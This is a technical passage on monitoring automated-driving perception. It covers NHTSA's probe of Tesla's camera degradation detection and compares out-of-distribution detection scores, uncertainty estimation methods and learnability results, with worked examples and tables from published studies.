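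Paragraph 7.1.3 gives no figure for how often or how quickly the system must recognise reduced range. The regulation therefore sets a numerical requirement for the sensors but not for the monitor that checks them, much as in ISO's public texts. Regulation 157 also doesn't cover driver assistance that a person must supervise constantly, and the best-documented dispute about a visibility monitor concerns a system of that type in the United States.

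### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision, using only cameras. Tesla used both cameras and radar until mid-2021. When it began to drop the radar, it developed a system to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver, and delivered it to new and existing cars as a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, calls this a degradation detection system.

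On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. Its opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that occurred after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The agency initially described the problem broadly, as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

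On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency had narrowed the alleged defect to the degradation detection system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency had by then counted nine incidents, with one person killed and one injured, and planned to analyse six more that might be related.

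In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't report how many seconds passed between alert and impact, so it's unclear how much more warning a driver would have needed.

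Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash. According to NHTSA, Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented three crashes, and it suggests that Tesla expected no effect on the other six.

Three out of nine, or 33%, probably understates the monitor's failure recall, because all nine cases ended in a crash and the sample leaves out drives on which a timely alert let the driver take over. Even without that bias, three out of nine is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 70%. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

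Tesla has also claimed to have eliminated the degradation from glare. In the document that closed the first phase, NHTSA cites an April 2025 earnings call on which Tesla presented "direct photon-counting" as the breakthrough that did this. If that is right, it would help with sun glare, but the claim doesn't extend to fog or dust. In March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed its update or which cars had it.

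### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The request defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. Wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure control with some light sources, but glare, fog and airborne dust can remain. NHTSA calls these conditions relatively common.

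Several of the questions amount to a specification for testing a visibility monitor. One breaks the time up much as the hardware safety documents do. For each condition that makes FSD disengage, Tesla has to state:

- the time from when the obstruction first comes into view until the system recognises it;
- the time from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage;
- the time from first detection until any alert to the driver;
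- the time from the alert until the system disengages.

The agency also wants a list of the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all. For each crash, it asks how many seconds before impact the last visibility alert came, a figure that is currently missing.

NHTSA also asks for the true and false positives and negatives, and the decision threshold, for two versions of the monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks how many training, validation and test examples showed fog, glare or dust. An engineer could use the true positives and false negatives to calculate the share of degraded scenes that each version detected, but not the share of perception failures.

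NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking and slowing related to reduced visibility, and whether these changes affected the rate of missed detections. They could have, because raising the alarm threshold to prevent needless braking on a hazy day normally also delays or removes some justified alarms. The agency hasn't claimed that this happened.

In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and requests any tests of the effect on drivers. Detecting fog in time doesn't help if the driver doesn't notice the warning. The agency writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to intervene. It also asks Tesla to justify public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

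The question that drew the most press attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss. The title makes that plausible, but the contents are not public, as Electrek acknowledges.

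Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those on photon counting, the radar document, the individual crashes and the reduction of false alarms. Answers to the questions on time intervals and error counts were still due on 12 August. Neither side appears to have published any answers, and they may never become public in full. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), one response from the first phase has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it.

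The investigation still seems to be open. A timeline Digital Trends compiled in October 2026 shows no step in it after the March upgrade. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, but it can also close the case without seeking one. So far NHTSA has raised concerns but has not found a defect.

### Limits of visibility monitoring

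Any engineer listing camera faults would put glare, fog and dust near the top. If NHTSA's concerns prove right, a monitor built to detect these conditions missed some of them and detected others too late to help. Even with a complete fault list, engineers still have to decide how much degradation the monitor should tolerate and how early it has to react.

Better visibility monitoring would also miss failures in clear images, such as the sharp, well-lit but unrecognisable sign in Hawkins's example, which would pass every check. To catch those, a monitor has to assess what is in the image as well as how well the camera recorded it.

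## Scores that flag unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector usually calculates an image's score from values that the perception network has already produced, so it adds little computing time. Knowing which unfamiliar inputs the score will flag is much harder than calculating it, because the developer usually has only normal data to set up the detector.

### From an image to an alarm

Suppose a network sorts road users into pedestrians, cars and cyclists. A typical detector works in five steps:

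1. The software takes a whole camera frame, or crops it to a box that the object detector has drawn.
2. The network turns the picture into features, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that describe what it contains.
3. The last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit. A higher logit means stronger evidence for that class.
4. The detector calculates a score from the logits, the features or the picture itself.
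5. If the score is beyond the threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

To choose the threshold, the developer might score 10,000 normal pictures that the network did not train on, then set it so that the 100 most unusual ones lie beyond it. The detector then flags about 1% of normal pictures, as long as those it sees on the road resemble the 10,000. This procedure doesn't measure what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch, because it uses only normal pictures.

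Whether to score crops or whole frames also matters. If the object detector misses a pedestrian, it draws no box, so there is no crop to score. The whole frame still includes the pedestrian, but a person 40 pixels wide and 100 tall fills only 0.2% of a 1920 × 1080 image and may hardly change its score. A later section covers a third option, scoring every pixel.

### Scores from the class outputs

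The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, or softmax confidence. The softmax function turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities that add up to one, and the score is the largest of them:

confidence = e^(largest logit) ÷ (e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K)

An input is flagged as unfamiliar when the network's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, is low. This method can miss unfamiliar objects because the probabilities only compare the known classes with each other. A network trained to recognize only pedestrians, cars and cyclists has to divide all its probability among those three, even when the picture shows a deer. If the deer looks a little like a car and nothing like the other two, the network can classify it as a car with very high confidence.

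Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits:

energy = −log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K)

Low energy suggests a familiar input, and high energy triggers the alarm. Two invented pictures show the difference:

| | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 8, 2, 1 | 2, −4, −5 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.997 | 0.997 |
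| Energy | −8.0 | −2.0 |

Each logit of the second picture is 6 lower than the corresponding logit of the first. The softmax function cancels this shift, but the energy preserves it, so an energy threshold of −5 would flag only the second picture. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair from a real network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. One of those photographs had a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.2, while a picture of a house number had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.1.

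"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that training lowers the energy of familiar images. In practice training usually does this, because it raises the logit of the correct class. But the training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so both pictures in the table would have the same loss. The loss doesn't require familiar inputs to have low energy, so the developer has to check that they do.

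Liu and colleagues tested both scores on six collections of foreign images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, an average of 51% of the foreign images passed as normal under softmax confidence and 33% under energy. The gain was smaller for pictures of textures, where the share that passed fell from 59% to 53%.

Another common measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The energy score had a slightly lower AUROC than the softmax score on two of the six collections.

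Readers comparing papers should check how each defines "FPR95". Liu and colleagues use it for the share of foreign images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. Henriksson and colleagues use it for the share of normal images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of foreign ones, so their figures can't be compared directly with Liu's.

### Distance and reconstruction

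Other scores measure how far the picture's features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, which Scholz and colleagues also tried on motor signals, first calculates the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix S, which records how widely the features vary and how they vary together. For a new picture with features h, the score is the distance to the nearest class:

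distance = smallest over c of √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

The matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where normal data vary little. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1, another has a standard deviation of 10, and the two are uncorrelated. A picture 5 units from the average in only the first feature has a distance of 5, while a picture 5 units away in only the second has a distance of 0.5.

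The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as one oval cloud around an average. Pedestrians may form several clouds, such as people walking, people sitting and people in wheelchairs. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't need an average. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it, the score is the distance from the picture's features to those of its k-th nearest neighbour, here among the training pictures:

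distance = |h − h₍ₖ₎|

The developer has to choose k. If the training data contain 20 people in wheelchairs, a detector with k = 5 will probably accept another. With k = 50, the fiftieth neighbour lies outside that group, so the detector may raise an alarm. The car also has to store the training features, or a sample of them, and search them for every picture.

Reconstruction error works on the picture itself. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture x into a short code and rebuilds a copy x̂ from that code. Its developer trains it on normal pictures only, in the hope that it will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly:

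error = average over all pixels of (x − x̂)²

An autoencoder's reconstruction error also depends on how detailed the image is. The blank side of an overturned trailer may be easy to reconstruct even if the training data contain nothing like it, while an ordinary street full of leaves and railings may be hard. The autoencoder is an additional network that has to run on every image.

### Training on sample anomalies

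All these scores can work with an ordinary trained network. Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The developer adds a collection of sample anomalies and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them:

loss = classification error on normal pictures + α × distance from equal probabilities on anomalies

The weight α sets how much the second part counts. In benchmark tests, Liu and colleagues used a large, varied collection of web images as anomalies, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR-10. The share of foreign test images that passed as normal fell from 51% to 8.5%. It fell to 3.3% with a variant that trains the energy directly, keeping it low for normal images and high for anomalies.

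Those results depend on the anomalies chosen. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network with another set of outlier images. Detection improved on most of their tests with new classes but not on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

In a second experiment, they trained a network on two known classes, keyboard and porcupine, and an anomaly class with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network then recognised bottles and cans as anomalies but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. A detector trained with ladders and mattresses on the road as anomalies could therefore work for similar debris but still accept an unfamiliar animal as a known road user.

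Outlier exposure can also make a network worse at recognizing known classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Li and colleagues, it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of known classes, such as pictures with added noise. The equivalent on the road would be a pedestrian in rain or at dusk, whom the network should still detect. The experiment used a small network and tiny pictures, so the size of the loss may not carry over to a car. But a developer who trains a perception network this way has to retest its perception as well as its ability to flag unfamiliar inputs. Training a separate network for monitoring avoids the problem but requires more computing.

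### A detector for cropped road users

Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, generated anomalies instead of choosing them. They trained a classifier together with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes artificial pictures and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They also trained the generator to make pictures that the classifier could not clearly assign to one class, and the classifier to give all classes equal probability on those pictures. The artificial anomalies should therefore lie near the borders between the known classes.

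After training, they calculated the average logit vector μ of each class. Their best score is the cosine similarity between a new picture's logits f and the average of the class that the network predicts:

similarity = (f · μ) ÷ (|f| × |μ|)

If the average were (8, 2, 1), the first picture in the earlier table would have a similarity of 1.00 and the second 0.05, even though their softmax confidence is identical. The calculation needs one run of the network per picture, while Monte Carlo dropout, an uncertainty method in the same comparison, needed 100.

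Nitsch and colleagues used crops of road users from two public driving datasets, KITTI (four classes) and nuScenes (ten classes), as normal data. The unfamiliar pictures came from the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. The table compares softmax and cosine similarity on the same trained networks. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises, across all thresholds, what share of the pictures a detector selects belong to the group it is meant to find.

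| Dataset and score | Best detection accuracy | AUPR for road users | AUPR for foreign pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, softmax | 84.6% | 79.0% | 94.7% |
| KITTI, cosine | 89.6% | 89.9% | 90.3% |
| nuScenes, softmax | 87.4% | 75.0% | 90.6% |
| nuScenes, cosine | 87.1% | 91.5% | 87.9% |

Cosine similarity was much better than softmax at picking out road users, the measure Nitsch and colleagues treat as central, but somewhat worse at picking out foreign pictures, which is closer to a monitor's task. They suspect this is because ImageNet also contains cars and other known classes, which their detector accepted, perhaps rightly. They couldn't easily remove those pictures because ImageNet's test set has no public labels.

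The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because they use the best possible threshold, which nobody can choose without having seen the foreign pictures. On KITTI, three of the tested methods had the same accuracy, 84.61%. That would happen if about 85% of the test pictures were foreign and the best threshold for those methods rejected every picture. If so, the cosine score was five percentage points more accurate than rejecting everything. This explanation is a guess, because it doesn't fit the 52% accuracy of softmax with ordinary training.

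The cosine score gave encouraging results in some individual cases. It accepted a new car and flagged a beer bike, a pedal-powered bar found in some German cities. It also flagged a Viennese horse-drawn carriage that the softmax score had accepted as a car. All three images were crops, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the object detector drew no box around the carriage.

### Equal accuracy, unequal detection

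A detector that uses a network's outputs also depends on how that network was trained. In experiments with CIFAR-10, Henriksson and colleagues found that random noise scored as more normal than photographs on one network. They attribute this failure to the noise producing stronger activations in the network than its own training images did, which made the noise score as very familiar.

Four networks were trained with identical settings. The table lists the AUROC of two scores on two out-of-distribution datasets, Tiny ImageNet (general photographs) and SVHN (house numbers). ODIN is a variant of softmax confidence that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input image.

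| Network | Photographs, softmax | Photographs, ODIN | House numbers, softmax | House numbers, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.953 | 0.972 |
| VGG16 | 0.849 | 0.865 | 0.893 | 0.882 |
| WRN-28 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.835 |
| WRN-40 | 0.865 | 0.878 | 0.895 | 0.894 |

With both scores, WRN-28 was the best of the four networks at detecting photographs and the worst at detecting house numbers. A developer who tested only on photographs would have chosen the worst one for house numbers.

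Henriksson and colleagues also saved each network after every tenth pass through the training data. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by as much as 10% on photographs and 20% on house numbers. Plain softmax confidence varied too, and it has nothing to tune, so poor tuning can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy and training loss did not predict which versions would detect unfamiliar inputs well.

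Their earlier study, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2019), found a more hopeful general trend. Across two networks, each trained in three ways, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. For the softmax score, it ranged from 0.805 at 86% accuracy to 0.875 at almost 95%. In the most accurate versions, however, the share of missed outliers rose again. Henriksson and colleagues attributed this partly to overfitting, when a network fits its training images so closely that it becomes overconfident on new ones, and partly to classes that appear in both the normal and the outlier datasets.

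These were small image classifiers, not pedestrian detectors, but if production networks behave similarly, a software update could weaken the monitor considerably while leaving perception accuracy unchanged.

### Likely images and normal images

A more direct approach is to estimate how probable each image is under the training distribution. Some generative models, which learn the distribution of images in order to produce new ones, can calculate a density p(x) for an image x. A detector can then flag images with low density, but this often fails. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), and others whom Li and colleagues cite, found that these models can assign a higher density to images from outside the training distribution than to images from within it.

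One possible reason is that the point of highest density may not resemble a typical example. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image were drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The density would be highest where every value is zero, which is a uniform grey image. Yet almost every image drawn would lie about 55 units from that point, and none would look uniformly grey. An alarm triggered by low density would not flag the grey image, because it has the highest density of any possible image.

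Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) place more emphasis on model errors. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) summarizes their finding that minimal errors in the estimated density can make detection fail even if normal and foreign images do not overlap.

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density estimate would not be enough to identify outliers. The probability that x is an outlier depends on the ratio p(x | outlier) ÷ p(x), and a model of normal data provides only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally probable under the curve for normal data, so they get the same density score, even though 2 is far more likely to be an outlier.

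In the example, the correct density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, gives 0.92, the best possible value, because it assigns lower density to larger numbers. If the outliers were centred on −2 instead, the same model would give only 0.08. The best detector therefore depends on which outliers will occur, and normal data contain no information about that.

### What can be learned from normal data

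Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable without restrictions on the data. They call it learnable if a single algorithm, given more and more normal data, approaches the lowest error that its class of detectors can reach for every combination of normal and foreign data under consideration.

Normal and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. At low resolution, for example, a pedestrian and a scarecrow can produce the same crop. The detector should accept that crop if scarecrows are rare and raise an alarm if they are common. Training data without scarecrows can't show how common they are, so no rule learned from those data can be the best one in both cases.

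Even if normal and foreign inputs never overlap, they can lie arbitrarily close together, and any finite set of normal examples leaves gaps where foreign ones could be. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can be impossible in this case even under a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the number of examples needed depend on the particular data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves impossibility results in a version of the theory that fits the usual evaluation measures.

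Both lines of work also contain positive results. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is learnable if foreign inputs are always at least a known distance from normal ones. Roughly, the detector accepts anything within that distance of a training example and rejects the rest. If the normal data also stay within a region of limited size, a fixed number of examples is enough for any given level of accuracy. Fang and colleagues prove that nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best possible result when there is such a gap and some further technical conditions hold.

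The number of examples can still be enormous. Dividing a ten-dimensional cube into tenths along each side gives ten billion cells, and image features often have hundreds of dimensions. Real data fill only a small part of that space, which may be why detectors do better in practice than the worst case suggests.

In a car, detection depends on whether the gap exists. There is plausibly a gap between road users and a sofa lying in the lane, but there is none for familiar-looking failures such as the pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. The theorems mean that a developer who claims a detector will catch unknown objects has to state how those objects differ from normal ones and provide evidence for that difference. They don't prove that a particular detector will fail on the road.

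### The wrong-question argument

Li and colleagues object more broadly that scores from classifiers don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based scores measure whether the features are unusual, and logit-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. A classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its known classes, and those features may not distinguish a new class from them.

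In one experiment, a network trained to separate airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When it was then given images of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Dogs and cats look different, but the training task did not require the network to tell them apart. Two kinds of image can therefore be as far apart as the learnability results require, yet lose that separation when the network turns them into features.

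Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on logits accepted more than 60% of foreign images on average when they accepted 95% of normal ones. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal and foreign images, to estimate how well any detector could separate them. Even with features from a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, this classifier had an error of more than 5%, measured as 1 minus its AUROC. The classifier could only draw a straight boundary, and a more flexible one might do better, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call this error irreducible. In any case, a detector in a car would not have the foreign examples to train on.

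One response is to use only the features that help detection. When Li and colleagues used out-of-distribution images to select those features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one out-of-distribution dataset made detection worse on others. Another response is to combine scores from features and logits, which helped some networks on images of textures but brought no consistent gain elsewhere.

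The argument is strong against the claim that a classifier's score can detect novelty in general, but weaker against using such a score to monitor perception. Many ImageNet pictures show several known objects, so more than one label is correct and the network is often uncertain. Li and colleagues count alarms on these pictures as errors because the pictures are not out-of-distribution. In a car, however, an alarm could be the right response to a familiar but ambiguous shape that might be a person or a post. An unfamiliar road user that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class is more dangerous, because a score based on the network's confidence then gives no warning.

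## Ensembles, dropout and predicted variance

Several networks may not all make the same confident mistake, so a monitor can compare their outputs and treat disagreement as a warning. A detector can also learn to predict how large its errors tend to be, such as how far the edge of a box may lie from the edge of the pedestrian. Both methods give an uncertainty for each detected object.

### Disagreement between networks

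A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point and with the training images in a different order. The car runs all of them on every image and averages their probabilities. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) reports that five networks are usually enough.

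Monte Carlo dropout gets several answers from a single network. Dropout is normally used only in training, where it switches off a random selection of the network's units to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also uses it on the road, running each image through the network 10 to 50 times with different units off each time. The car has to store only one network, but computing time increases with the number of runs.

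For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a box contains a pedestrian, entropy expresses the uncertainty of a probability p in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged probability has two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The technical name for the disagreement term is mutual information. Three cases with two members show how the split works.

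| Pedestrian probability from each member | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, both networks output a probability near 0.5, which suggests aleatoric uncertainty from an ambiguous image, such as one of a small figure in spray. In the second, one network outputs a probability near 1 and the other near 0. This suggests epistemic uncertainty, since the training data probably did not determine the answer. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so only the difference between the networks' outputs distinguishes them.

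If the object in the third case is a pedestrian, both networks are wrong and every measure is zero. Networks trained on the same images can share a gap in what they learned, much as two lockstep processors share a software error. Modern training practice makes this more likely. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), developers often fine-tune one large pretrained network, and ensemble members made this way are expected to lack the necessary diversity.

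### A variance for each edge of the box

Entropy covers what an object is, but a detector can also be wrong about where it is. To estimate that uncertainty, the developer gives the network an extra output for each box coordinate, a predicted variance σ². The network learns it through the Gaussian likelihood loss:

loss = (y − μ)² ÷ (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Here y is the true coordinate and μ the predicted one. A larger variance shrinks the first term and increases the second, so the loss is lowest when σ equals the actual error. The variance needs no labels because the network learns from its training errors that, for example, boxes around half-hidden people tend to be less accurate.

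The resulting estimates partly reflect the type of sensor. For cars in the KITTI driving dataset, Feng and colleagues found that a camera detector's box uncertainty had a correlation of 0.49 with occlusion and only 0.09 with distance. For a lidar detector, the correlation was 0.13 with occlusion and 0.55 with distance, which makes sense because a distant car returns few laser points.

However, the loss has a bias. In *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, Harakeh and Waslander (2021) trace it to the loss's shape, which penalizes a variance that is too small much more than one that is too large. They recommend training with the energy score instead. This score is the average distance between the true box and boxes sampled from the predicted distribution, minus half the average distance between the sampled boxes. The table shows the loss and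 the energy score for a single edge that is 10 pixels off.

| Predicted standard deviation | Gaussian likelihood loss | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 50.0 | 9.4 |
| 10 pixels | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 100 pixels | 4.6 | 23.8 |

The likelihood loss only slightly penalizes a tenfold overestimate of variance. Harakeh and Waslander trained three detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and with this loss two of them (DETR and RetinaNet) learned to predict high variances for both good and bad boxes. Training DETR with the energy score instead reduced its calibration error for boxes from 0.051 to 0.007 and raised its mean average precision from 37.1% to 40.0%. The third detector, Faster R-CNN, hardly changed, because its training uses few badly placed candidate boxes and the likelihood loss's bias toward high variance therefore has less effect.

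RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN had a second problem whichever loss they used. Their predicted uncertainty fell as boxes got worse once the intersection over union (IoU) with the true box was below 0.5. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Both detectors learn box coordinates mostly from candidates with an IoU between 0.5 and 0.9. A badly misplaced box around a vehicle could therefore have lower uncertainty than a moderately misplaced one, when a monitor needs it to have higher uncertainty. DETR learns from candidates of every quality and did not have this problem.

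### Combining boxes from several networks

Averaging the outputs of several networks is easy for image classifiers, because each network gives one answer per image. An object detector gives a list of boxes, and the lists from five networks may differ in length, so the software must match the boxes that belong to the same object before averaging them.

Detectors also propose many overlapping boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes its near-duplicates. The software can match boxes across networks before this step, when there are many candidates, or after it, when each network has a short final list. Feng and colleagues tried both, grouping boxes with an IoU of at least 0.9. This threshold is strict for small objects. If two boxes for the same pedestrian are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall but offset sideways by 3 pixels, their IoU is 0.86, so the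 software would treat the pedestrian as two.

Once the boxes match, their variances combine:

total variance = variance between members' predictions + average of the variances they predict

Suppose two networks put the left edge of a pedestrian at pixel 100 and pixel 108, each with a predicted standard deviation of 3 pixels. The average position is 104. The variance between the two positions is 16, which estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the average predicted variance is 9, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The total variance is 25, or a standard deviation of 5 pixels.

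The variance formula is misleading when only one of five networks detects the pedestrian. The group then contains one box, so the variance between members is zero, as if all five agreed perfectly. To avoid this, the developer has to count the four empty results as votes for "no object", so that the disagreement appears in the class probability.

### What ensembles add and what they cost

Feng and colleagues applied these methods to the same RetinaNet detector and trained it on about 70,000 images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. The table gives some of their results on BDD100K's own test images. The box score is the negative log likelihood, so lower is better.

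| Method | Mean average precision | Box score | Images per second | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detector | 28.6% | none | 22.0 | 45 ms |
| Predicted variance | 28.5% | 15.3 | 15.0 | 67 ms |
| Predicted variance, 10 dropout runs | 27.5% | 15.4 | 2.6 | 383 ms |
| Five networks, matched before suppression | 29.2% | 15.2 | 6.1 | 165 ms |
| Five networks, matched after suppression | 29.2% | 15.2 | 3.4 | 299 ms |
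| Dropout runs only, no predicted variance | 28.1% | 2,807 | 2.5 | 408 ms |

Predicting the variance greatly improved the box score, while adding an ensemble barely changed it and dropout made it slightly worse. Feng and colleagues conclude that the gains from ensembles and dropout did not justify the extra computation. They suggest that training on 70,000 images leaves little epistemic uncertainty. That may be true for ordinary cars and people, but their tests did not deliberately include unfamiliar objects, for which an ensemble should help most.

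The times come from a desktop computer with an Nvidia Titan V graphics card, and even the plain detector would be too slow for a camera that delivers an image every 33 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.6 metres in 45 milliseconds and 5.3 metres in 383. A newer chip would shorten all of these times, so the ratios are more informative. Dropout made the variance detector almost six times slower, and the ensembles made it 2.5 to 4.5 times slower. In a vehicle, the detector shares a fixed power and memory budget with tracking and planning, and its longest processing time for an image matters more than the average. Feng and colleagues did not measure power use, memory use or the longest processing time. Running the five networks on separate processors would save time but would not reduce the hardware or energy needed.

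Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network would give developers the same benefits as an ensemble for the same computing power. They accept that an ensemble beats its own members, but dispute the usual explanation, which is that members reveal unfamiliar data by disagreeing more on it. They compared images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, and found nearly the same disagreement on shifted data as on normal data. Most of the extra disagreement on shifted data therefore came with extra uncertainty in each member, which a single network could also show.

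In another test, an ensemble of four small networks and a single wider network performed about equally well overall and improved on largely the same images. The relationship between accuracy on normal data and accuracy on shifted data was the same for ensembles and single networks.

This is good evidence against using an ensemble by default, but weaker evidence about road hazards. Abe and colleagues tested image classifiers, and their shifted images showed the same classes as the training data but came from different sources or had added blur or fog. They also compared averages over many images. In a rare case where one network reports a pedestrian with high confidence and another reports none with high confidence, a monitor could react to the contradiction, whereas a single larger network would give it only one output. A developer would have to measure how often such contradictions coincide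 with real misses.

### Uncertainty from a single run

Because repeated runs require more computation, several methods try to estimate epistemic uncertainty in one run. Variance propagation treats dropout as a source of measurement error and calculates how that error spreads from layer to layer. Its results are comparable to those of Monte Carlo dropout, according to *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, a Fraunhofer IKS white paper by Henne, Gansloser and colleagues.

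Distance-aware methods constrain training so that clearly different images keep clearly different features, and they increase the uncertainty estimate with distance from the training data. They are meant to prevent the loss of separation that Li and colleagues saw between dogs and cats.

Evidential methods make the network output an amount of evidence for each possible answer. With K possible answers,

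uncertainty = K ÷ (K + total evidence)

For the question "pedestrian or not", K is 2. If the network finds no evidence either way, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With 49 units of evidence on each side, the probability is still 0.5, but the uncertainty is only 0.02. A single network can thus, at least in principle, distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026), in *Ev-YOLO*, applied this to the detector YOLOv8, which already describes the position of each box edge as probabilities over 16 intervals. They replaced both these probabilities and the class probabilities with evidence. During training, a penalty discourages evidence for wrong answers. At full strength, it made the training of the box edges collapse, so they capped it at a tenth of that strength. The estimated uncertainty therefore depends partly on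 a setting the developer chooses. The network is also trained only on familiar images, so tests have to check whether it outputs low evidence for unfamiliar ones.

### How the estimates hold up under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared many methods on shifted data and found that every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Ensembles did best on most measures, which accounts for much of their reputation.

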